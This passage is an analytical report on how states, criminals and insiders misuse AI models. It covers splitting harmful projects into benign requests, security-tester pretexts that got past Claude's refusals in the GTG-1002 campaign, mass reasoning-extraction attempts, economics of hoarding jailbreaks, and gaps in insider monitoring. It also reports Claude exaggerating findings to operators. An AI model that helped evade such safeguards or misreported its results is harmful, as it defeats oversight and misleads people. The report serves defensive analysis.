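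*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that an attacker who splits a harmful project into benign questions doesn't need to disguise them or trick the model into answering. The attacker then combines the answers. A defence can therefore resist every known jailbreak prompt and still fail to stop the project.

A language model can divide a project into innocent parts, so this step doesn't require an expert. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o divide 253 harmful tasks into an average of six parts each. They gave it only the task and the setting in which the target would be working. To check that the parts looked benign, they had three classifiers judge each part without seeing the overall task or the neighbouring parts. Someone still has to put the results together, and a novice may not notice if one is wrong or missing.

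Researchers usually propose reviewing whole sessions, because weak signs can add up. In a hypothetical example, one project in 1,000 is malicious, and each request is twice as likely to appear in a malicious project as in an honest one. After one request, the chance that the project is malicious is 0.2%. If the signs are independent, that chance rises to about 6% after six requests and 51% after ten. A provider that stopped every project after ten such requests would be wrong about half the time, so a closer review or a request for identification might be better than a ban.

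The timing of the alarm also matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* defines a "harm window" for AI agents, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall aim. If a project has ten steps and the seventh is the first harmful one, a monitor has about four steps to respond. If only the last step is harmful, the monitor has hardly any time, and the provider must either act on suspicion or risk acting too late.

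Reviewing sessions also works only if the provider can see enough of the project. An attacker can spread the parts over several accounts or companies, or give the most revealing parts to an open-weight model and ask the guarded model only for the rest. Honest professionals also divide their work and use several tools, so a gap in the record isn't good evidence of an attack.

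## State-sponsored groups

State-sponsored groups can use the same tactics as other social engineers, such as posing as security testers or splitting up a project. The attackers may be intelligence officers, contractors working for a government, or freelancers whom the authorities tolerate because they are useful. A company that sees only their messages and account details may struggle to tell these attackers from one another or from criminals.

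### How confidently a company can identify a state

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic was highly confident that two Iranian surveillance units had ties to paramilitary security bodies. It had medium confidence that a contractor was monitoring dissidents for Chinese officials. It had low confidence that another contractor, who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, was working for Chinese state security.

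Some of the best evidence of state sponsorship comes from the attackers' own carelessness. Staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to hide their location, then told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. But people can also lie about their sponsors. A group of Russian drone developers said the Ministry of Defence funded them. Anthropic couldn't verify this and concluded that they were freelancers.

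An operation that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 is harder to classify. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", the company's label for people who misuse AI.) Its members used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and to collect material of interest to Chinese intelligence. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. They might have been contractors, recruits in training or students hoping to sell what they found.

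### What a government adds

For an attacker talking to a chatbot, a state's patience and legal protection matter more than the large budgets in RAND's upper levels. A foreign provider can usually do nothing worse than ban people whose own government approves of their work. Anthropic describes a platform that gave virologists, some of them at military institutes, covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days.

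A state can also supply subject experts and its own models. A researcher whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences had Claude write software for deciding which air defences to jam, and connected the software to a model on a private network. A consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not shut the system down.

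### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

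The operators chose the targets. Software they had built then divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude carried out the tasks, and people approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

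Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pattern and speed of the requests, which reached several per second. The estimate therefore measures how much of the activity was automated, which may differ from how much of the success was due to Claude.

The pretext worked long enough for the campaign to begin, but the group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Monitoring across conversations stopped the campaign after refusals had failed to, but by then the group had broken into several organisations.

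Claude also misled the operators. It often exaggerated its findings, claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which experienced hackers can do more easily than novices.

Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, questioned how much the report proved. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025), he pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. He also said that critics found the AI's role unclear, and suggested that Claude's false claims might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded.

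Anthropic's report also gives no grounds for attributing the campaign to China, and by September 2026 the company was calling it "suspected" state-sponsored. The account of how the group got past Claude's refusals is easier to accept because the methods were ordinary. Attackers without a government behind them could also lie about their job and split a project into separate tasks. The group put most of its effort into the software that linked those tasks together.

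### A Russian operation and its criminal counterparts

Anthropic's later cases include both a state operation and criminals who used the same models. The state operation, GTG-20006, is a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

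The group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If any did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Normally, a defender who learns to detect a tool gains some time while the attacker writes a new one. Automatic rebuilding could remove most of that time, though Anthropic says only that this is possible "in theory".

This case is better supported than GTG-1002. Anthropic published indicators of compromise and named the malware. It also notes that in July 2026 Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, which is to take over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests' devices.

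GTG-50014 covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

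The criminals also stole API keys from their victims. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, at the owner's expense and hidden among the owner's normal traffic. A lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations using only stolen keys.

| | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | GTG-50014 | GTG-50029 |
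|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attribution** | Suspected Chinese state group | Russian state espionage | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | One hacktivist |
| **Targets** | About 30 organisations | More than 20 organisations | Whatever was exposed, including an airline and software suppliers | 42 organisations |
| **Known results** | A handful of intrusions | Email from at least eight organisations, among other thefts | Over a terabyte of data from one company alone | Access to at least 14 organisations |
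| **Access to Claude** | Accounts, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | Included stolen keys | Stolen keys |
| **Way past the refusals** | Security-testing pretext and divided tasks | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The hacktivist got into a third of the targets, apparently a higher rate than GTG-1002's, but political websites are probably easier to break into than major technology companies.

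The model can still refuse an attacker who has a stolen key, and Anthropic doesn't explain why Claude went along with the last three operations. Misuse would be harder to notice if the key's owner had a good record, or even an exemption from some filters.

### How state-linked users got past refusals

The attackers used mostly simple methods in the other cases that Anthropic describes in more detail. Claude refused to produce a report for a Chinese police operation that monitored dissent. When the user asked again in a different way, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, who did better by splitting the work into smaller sessions. It also refused explicit requests from the Iranian surveillance units to profile people, but helped with much of the software for doing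 so.

Others switched to models with weaker safeguards. The virologists' platform began using a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. A researcher working on bird flu spent weeks using two of Anthropic's least capable models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judges that this researcher got much less help as a result.

Google has seen similar pretexts. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that in 2025 some users posed as students in capture-the-flag competitions (hacking contests on practice systems). The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that told Gemini to act as a security expert while it looked for flaws in routers. A casual user could try any of these methods, so although the published cases are evidence that states misuse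 models, we can learn little from them about how well a state could attack a strong safeguard if it had to.

### Networks of accounts

The largest account networks that Anthropic has described belonged to companies that wanted to copy Claude. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It's a standard technique, but Anthropic forbids competitors to use Claude for it without permission. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI laboratories of doing so since February 2026, mostly through resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Four of its accusations include enough detail to work out how busy each account was:

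| Company | Accounts | Traffic | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million exchanges on the busiest day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 requests in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in 10 days | About 6 |

An account that sends 860 messages a day is easy to notice, but one that sends six looks like an ordinary customer. At the rate in the table, Moonshot's network could have made the 5,000 attempts in the earlier example in about four hours, with roughly one message from each account.

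Bans did not stop these networks for long. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group, part of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An attacker therefore doesn't have to build its own network. Criminals can rent from the same resellers as states, so a state has less of an advantage than its resources suggest. Sharing is also risky for attackers, because an investigation of one customer can expose the others.

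One laboratory also used its access to run an automated search like those described earlier. Claude normally withholds its full reasoning, partly to make copying harder. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting that reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign. This is a rare public example of someone outside research searching for a weakness on this scale and then exploiting it.

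Anthropic attributes the copying to companies, and it's unclear how far the Chinese government was involved. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions that three American agencies, including the FBI, also accused Chinese AI companies of systematic copying. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* reports that Google had seen private companies around the world frequently try to copy its models, but had seen no direct attacks on leading models by state hacking groups.

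### Has AI closed the gap between states and individuals?

Anthropic claims that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. Its main evidence is that a hacktivist, several criminals and a Russian espionage operator all ran campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. It concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack.

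Google has reported some independent support. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first case it had seen of attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google had high confidence that the attackers had used an AI model, based on the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. The attackers were criminals, and Google thinks it may have stopped them before they could use the exploit.

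Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the likely impact. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28), explaining about 8% of its variation. The number of hacking techniques an account used was a similarly poor guide to risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum score with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts they rated medium risk.

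The study is limited evidence for Anthropic's claim. Claude graded the users' skill, and the team included only accounts whose techniques it knew enough to classify. More importantly, the published results don't compare state-sponsored accounts with the rest. They suggest that skilled users aren't much more dangerous than unskilled ones, but not that state-sponsored attackers look like other attackers.

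Anthropic's cases suggest that one person can now do what once took a team. They don't show that this person can match a state that uses the same models, because the state's people have also become more productive. Google Threat Intelligence Group gave some support to this second view in the February edition of its tracker, which described attackers' benefits from AI as productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. By May it had seen APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits, a kind of automation that adds to the group's existing abilities.

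AI also does not change some differences between states and individuals. The operation in Syria looked for people who still had relatives in Xinjiang, China. The ability to pressure them through those relatives depended on China's domestic security services, and no model could have provided it.

Anthropic still treats sophistication as evidence. In a case about research into American microwave weapons, it inferred "state-grade tradecraft" from the breadth and sophistication of the user's work. If its general claim is right, that inference could be a mistake, because a capable model can produce thorough work for anyone.

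An example shows how much AI could weaken sophistication as a sign of state sponsorship. Suppose that one malicious operation in 100 has a state sponsor, and that 90% of state operations look sophisticated. If only 1% of the others do, a sophisticated-looking operation has about a 48% chance of being state-sponsored. If AI raises that 1% to 50%, the chance falls to about 2%. A provider that reserved its closest scrutiny for sophisticated users would direct nearly all of it at criminals and hobbyists. It would also miss states that use simple methods, as GTG-1002 did with its pretext.

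Anthropic suggests that intent now distinguishes these attackers better than skill does. Their choice of targets can reveal intent, since few criminals would spend days studying a military drone's vision system. Their behaviour inside a victim's network is also informative. Guru's team found that accounts that used AI for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others in the same network) scored about ten points above the average. But both signs appear only once an attack is under way. When the first message arrives, the provider has little more than the user's words, and a spy can use the same words as an honest tester.

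### Would a capable attacker save its best jailbreaks?

If the known cases involve only simple methods, states may be holding better ones back. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* makes this argument, which rests on four premises:

1. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block.
2. A jailbreak found today may still work on later models.
3. The same jailbreak will be worth more on a later model, because that model can do more.
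4. Some attackers are patient enough to plan around this.

If all four hold, the attacks developers observe are weaker than those they will face later, and today's safeguards look stronger than they are. The essay compares this to the way attackers already stockpile software exploits.

It then works out how long to wait. Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life, the time in which it has a 50% chance of ceasing to work, and let *τ* be the time in which models' capabilities double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the value of a working jailbreak. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

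*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is its value if it does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay, *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or about 1.44*h* − *τ*. If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The essay takes 4.3 months for *τ*, from measurements by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete. The results depend heavily on the half-life:

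| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | The same |
| 3 months | About a day | The same |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |

An unused jailbreak can also stop working because developers keep changing their safeguards. Nobody has published a half-life for jailbreaks that attackers keep secret. Software flaws are a doubtful guide. The essay cites an estimate that they typically stay undiscovered for about five years, but a flaw remains in a program until someone changes the relevant code, whereas a developer may retrain a model or its classifiers several times a year. The biological jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert found in Grok 4.3 had stopped working by Grok 4.5. Developers that search for jailbreaks themselves, as OpenAI does, could also find and block one that no attacker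 has used. If these changes bring the half-life below about three months, hoarding jailbreaks isn't worthwhile.

A spy may also need the information now. If a jailbreak has a half-life of six months, and the intelligence it could help to collect also loses half its value every six months, the combined half-life is three months. The best delay then shrinks from 4.4 months to about a day. A government at war probably has more reason to hurry than one preparing for a distant conflict.

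The model also leaves out the effort of finding a replacement. If experts can break an AI system's cyber safeguards in six hours, as they did with GPT-5.5, a state with its own full-time experts gains little by saving a jailbreak it could replace in a day. States have more reason to save good jailbreaks when they are harder to find, so stronger safeguards might encourage saving.

The essay also points out that some expert groups may not have tried to jailbreak models at all, because the models weren't yet useful enough to them. A classifier update won't make these groups' skills obsolete. If they start once models improve, attacks could become much stronger even if nobody has stored any jailbreaks. This seems a better reason than the formula to expect that today's cases understate what states can do.

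### The cases that nobody caught

Anthropic's reports cover only the operations it detected. It detected GTG-1002 because of the group's sustained activity, and might have missed a quieter group. Suppose equal numbers of noisy and quiet groups misuse a model, and the provider catches 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. Noisy groups would then make up 90% of the known cases, making state attackers look more careless than they are.

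The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being monitored, so the data in Guru's study probably understate what the most capable ones are doing. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models. The safeguards may have kept states away, or some states may have used the models without being noticed.

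Anthropic's published cases are also a biased sample. The company chose the most notable and novel ones and says they aren't typical misuse, so they probably make the average attacker look more capable than it is. They can still leave out the most capable attackers. Even the companies' combined reports would miss a state's use of an open-weight model on its own computers, because no provider could monitor it.

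## Insiders

A state that can't get what it wants from a guarded model can look for someone with better access. An insider has something that no message to the system could obtain, such as access to an unsafeguarded model, permission to change the public version's instructions or filters, or an account that the developer has exempted from some checks. Many insiders work for the developer, but others work for its contractors, testers or customers.

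The simplest case is an employee who uses a model without safeguards and can ask it a forbidden question outright. Developers need such models for research, since they can't measure how much a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them. Staff may also have access to models that customers can't use. Anthropic has one somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model and plans to keep it internal, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report from August.

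An employee who can change a public system's instructions or filters doesn't need a special model. Developers place a standing text, the system prompt, before each conversation, and editing it can change how the system treats millions of people. Loosening a filter for a single account would affect far fewer conversations, but colleagues would be less likely to notice.

Developers agree to loosen safeguards for outside testers and vetted customers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. A developer may know such an organisation well but know little about the person using the model.

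Someone hired under a false identity could end up in any of these positions. One way to catch a dishonest employee is to look for a change in behaviour, such as a sudden interest in files unrelated to the job. This insider planned the misuse before starting work, so there may be no period of honest behaviour to compare against.

### What to measure instead of expert-hours

An employee with access to an unsafeguarded model needs no jailbreak. Breaking GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards took six hours of expert work, and doubling that time would not hinder such an employee. RAND's attacker budgets are also a poor guide to insider risk, since its OC3 level includes insiders with hardly any money. The risk depends more on how many people hold each permission, what the developer records, and how many people must approve a change.

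The earlier formula for independent attempts also applies to people who hold the same permission. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of being willing to misuse it, the chance that at least one is willing is 0.2% for a team of 20, 26% for 3,000 people and 99.3% for 50,000. The real chance per person is unknown but probably rises with the value of the access, because outsiders have more reason to offer bribes or apply for the job.

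Requiring a second person to approve each change can substantially reduce the risk from insiders. Suppose 200 engineers can each change a filter, and one engineer in 1,000 would abuse that access. The chance that at least one of the 200 would do so is 18%. If every change needs two engineers, the chance that the group contains two willing ones is only 1.7%, and those two would still have to find each other. Careless review reduces the benefit. If honest reviewers approve one bad change in ten, the risk from a single attempt roughly doubles to 3.4%, and a lone dishonest engineer can try again.

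Monitoring a sample of prompts is much better at catching prolonged misuse than a single forbidden question. Savvy Monk, a newsletter, reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring covers at least 10% of most employees' prompts to Claude Code. If the monitor picked one prompt in ten at random, it would have a 90% chance of missing a single forbidden question, but only about a 4% chance of missing all 30 prompts in a longer project.

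According to the same newsletter, a supervising model that watches code edits and commands also raises about 10,000 alarms a week. Checking them all by hand, at five minutes each, would take 21 people working full time. These figures are second-hand and seem to predate Anthropic's announcement that its offline monitoring covers most internal use of its frontier agents.

### Proven misuse and exposure

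Some public cases involve actual misuse of an insider's access, while others show only that people had access they could have misused.

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to Gizmodo, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on the social network X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

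xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), it conceded that someone had got round this process, and promised further checks on what employees could change. The software evidently allowed a change that nobody had reviewed. A rule that two people must approve a change gives little protection unless the software enforces it.

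The public account comes from xAI. The company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI also published Grok's system prompts, which helps outsiders notice a suspicious edit if the published prompts are the ones in use, but doesn't reveal changes to filters. The incident concerned political remarks, which are much milder than help with a weapon, but an insider who can add a political instruction may also be able to add one that tells the model to trust a particular user.

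Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who got jobs at technology companies under false identities. They used Claude to invent careers, prepare for interviews and then do the work. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with holding a job. Anthropic says they seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude's help. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could send. AI seems to have removed that limit, and each operative can probably now hold several jobs at once.

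The operatives wanted salaries, which the FBI says bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year for North Korea's weapons programmes. The report is strong evidence that people with false identities can get past hiring checks, but it doesn't name an AI developer among the employers, so it is no evidence that anyone has reached an unsafeguarded model this way. About 61% of the operatives' use of Claude was for building the visible parts of websites and applications. An AI company that hired one of them for such work would have no reason to grant access to an unsafeguarded model, so restricting access to those who need it could limit the damage after hiring checks had failed.

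A third case began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. The report relied on documents and one unnamed person. SiliconANGLE (2026) also mentions screenshots and a live demonstration, and says the group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors.

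Besides the contractor's access, the group needed to know where the model was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group guessed the location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training company Mercor. In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating, but not that the access had taken place, and said it had found no breach beyond the vendor's systems.

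Nobody reported that the group had used Mythos in an attack. According to Tom's Hardware, the group's members kept to simple tasks to avoid being noticed. If so, fear of monitoring limited what they did with the model even after the access controls had failed.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". In the earlier example, a group of 3,000 people had a 26% chance of including at least one misuser. But far more people would let a friend try a new model than would help to build a weapon, so Lindner may well be right about leaks. He also concluded that China must already have access, but a leak to an online forum is very weak evidence of that.

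The largest known exposure was accidental. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers its policy describes.

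The contractors' model presumably still had some protection from its training to refuse. But at that time many published jailbreaks worked on most models without classifiers, so a determined contractor might have needed only minutes to get past that training. According to a news summary on the investment platform Webull, apparently about the same fault, Anthropic fixed it and found no evidence of misuse. This is only mildly reassuring, because with logging off Anthropic would have had less evidence to search.

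None of these cases involves an employee who used an unsafeguarded model to plan an attack. Such misuse may be rare, but it would also be easy to miss. Mowshowitz lists another disclosure from Anthropic's August report, an instance in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions, so gaps in monitoring are not limited to contractors.

### Leaders as insiders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the people who run an AI project are themselves a threat. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse or warn the public. Sufficiently capable AI could do these people's work and so remove the need for their cooperation. A leader might replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to the leader, secretly build the same loyalty into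 systems that other institutions use, or keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons and persuasion for a small group.

The full argument concerns future systems that could replace most of an organisation, but a narrower version already applies. A chief executive who can order an engineer to disable a filter has, in effect, that engineer's permissions, so Anthropic's recommendations for the industry count chief executives among the insiders. The engineer may still refuse or tell someone, but this restraint on the executive weakens as AI agents take over the engineer's work.

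Leaders also undermine two-person approval. The fall from 18% to 1.7% in the earlier example depends on each engineer deciding independently. If the same executive can promote or dismiss both of them, the second approval adds much less protection.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies write and enforce rules against misuse by their own people. Clear rules would help an employee recognise an improper order and justify refusing it. But a leader who can change the rules can allow such an order, so someone outside the leader's control needs to protect the rules.

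They also recommend audits for hidden loyalties. An auditor needs access to models, records and staff, all of which the company's leaders control. Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. That may be enough to investigate known incidents, but an auditor meant to restrain a company's leaders would need a contract that those leaders can't allow to lapse.

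Their third proposal is to share the most capable systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive use of them. This most directly counters a leader who wants a monopoly, but it increases the number of ordinary insiders. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic gave Mythos to about 40 companies, and it apparently leaked on the first day. A partial solution is to share only the version with safeguards, and to tell outside parties which versions without safeguards exist and who has used them.

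One objection is that someone must hold final authority. A faulty filter could block doctors during an outbreak, and a committee might take days to agree on a repair. A committee that can veto everything also has a great deal of power.

The objection applies much more to slow decisions than to shared ones. A company could let any engineer on duty shut a system down or tighten a filter, but require several people to agree before anyone loosens one, including someone the chief executive can't dismiss. In an emergency, the chief executive could loosen a filter alone for 24 hours, with automatic notice to the board and an outside auditor so that the decision couldn't be secret. This arrangement would fail if the board always sided with the chief executive, or if a government ordered all of them to comply. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want governments to set limits on their own use of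 AI.

### The model as a last check

If AI agents replace the employees who might have refused an order, the model's refusals become more important. A developer can train a model to decline harmful requests from anyone, including the developer's own staff. A chief executive who wanted help with a cyberattack would then get the same refusal as a customer.

A model's refusals restrain insiders only if those insiders can't switch to a version without safeguards. If one such version were freely available on an internal server, the other versions' refusals wouldn't matter. Staff with access to the weights could also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

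The refusals are still useful if the developer controls who can make and run unsafeguarded versions. A dishonest employee then has to request a restricted model or start a training run instead of typing a question. Both steps leave records and may need a colleague's approval. The protection depends on how well those steps are controlled, but a training run is easier to notice than one question among thousands.

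A model that guards against its own developer could also block legitimate work. Safety researchers have to ask dangerous questions, and the model can't verify that an employee is running an authorised test, just as it can't verify that a customer is a penetration tester. A model that resisted retraining or shutdown would be worse, because the developer couldn't correct its mistakes. It is safer to let the model decline to help but not obstruct people who want to shut it down, retrain it or replace it. An insider with permission to retrain the model can still remove its refusals under this rule, so the developer has to restrict that permission separately.

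Training may also be a weak defence against altered instructions. Grok followed the unauthorised change to its prompt, but that change concerned a political subject, and a developer would normally train a model much harder to refuse help with weapons than to avoid such a subject.

### What each control stops

Four controls cover most of these insiders, but each has gaps and costs researchers something:

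| Control | Insiders it stops best | Insiders it misses | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Least access:** people have only the permissions their current task requires | Staff in unrelated jobs, including anyone hired under a false identity for routine work | A researcher whose job requires an unsafeguarded model | People wait for permission, and fewer can study a hazard |
| **Two-person approval:** the software rejects a change until a second person agrees | A lone employee who wants to alter instructions or filters | Two people who conspire, a leader who can order both, or a tester who changes nothing | Small for changes to safeguards, but large if it applies to every experiment |
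| **Logs the user can't edit** | Employees, testers and customers with long projects and something to lose | Someone who needs one answer, or who expects to be out of reach before anyone reads the log | Reviewers' time, less privacy, and a growing store of dangerous answers to protect |
| **Outside audit** | Leaders, and staff whose managers ignore warnings | Anyone who finishes before the auditor looks, or a leader who can end the contract | Staff time, and disclosure of confidential work |

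Requiring two people to approve changes to safeguards probably gives the most protection for the effort. These changes should be far less common than experiments, and a mistake in one can affect every user. A second approver would also catch some accidents, and might have asked why one setting on the feedback platforms turned off the logs as well as the classifiers.

Least access is harder on researchers, but time limits can ease the burden. If 200 researchers each need an unsafeguarded model for one month a year, permanent access gives all 200 the chance to misuse it at any time. If access instead expires after a month, and the projects are spread evenly over the year, about 17 people have it at once. Time limits would do little against someone who waits for their month to misuse the model, so the developer would still need to log what people ask it.

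Anthropic says it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Staff with a good reason will presumably still be able to run such agents deliberately. If one employee can override the controls without leaving a record, they will prevent accidents but do little to slow a dishonest insider.

Outside organisations are harder to supervise. Anthropic has asked those that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices, but it can't directly observe how they choose and supervise their staff. It can still keep its own logs if the model runs on servers it controls. It could also give each tester a separate account, so that if someone shares access with friends, it can at least see from the logs whose account they used.

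## What an attacker gains from a jailbreak

An insider with an unsafeguarded model and an outsider with a good jailbreak can both get forbidden answers, but those answers may not help them much. Uplift is what an attacker can do with the model beyond what they could do without it. If an attacker's chance of causing some harm *H* is *p*₀ without the model and *p*₁ with it, the model adds (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*H* to the expected harm. The uplift is zero for someone who could have found the same answer in a library, no matter how dangerous the answer is.

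### Weapons scientists and novices

A state that wants a biological weapon can employ weapons scientists, who already know most of what a chatbot could tell them. A novice has no such help, so a model could make an otherwise hopeless project possible. In biology, safeguards therefore seem to matter most against attackers with few resources, whom Anthropic's main protections against misuse are meant to stop.

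The argument depends partly on how many attackers there are of each kind. In an invented example, a model raises a state programme's chance of success from 60% to 62%, and a novice's from 0.1% to 1%. The state gains 2 percentage points and each novice only 0.9, but if 1,000 novices try, the model adds nine expected successes among them and 0.02 for the state. A state also has to fear retaliation, which might keep it from using a weapon it has made.

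However, this argument holds only if novices can use the help. Making a weapon also takes materials, practical skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. The person who gains most may therefore be someone with partial expertise, such as a trained biologist who lacks one speciality. They would know enough to spot wrong answers but would still need the help.

### A laboratory trial with novices

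*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a standard laboratory virus. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the first group had roughly the help that a successful jailbreak would provide.

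The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group, which had no models (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, or from roughly 1.6% to 17%. The team had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without models and 40% with them.

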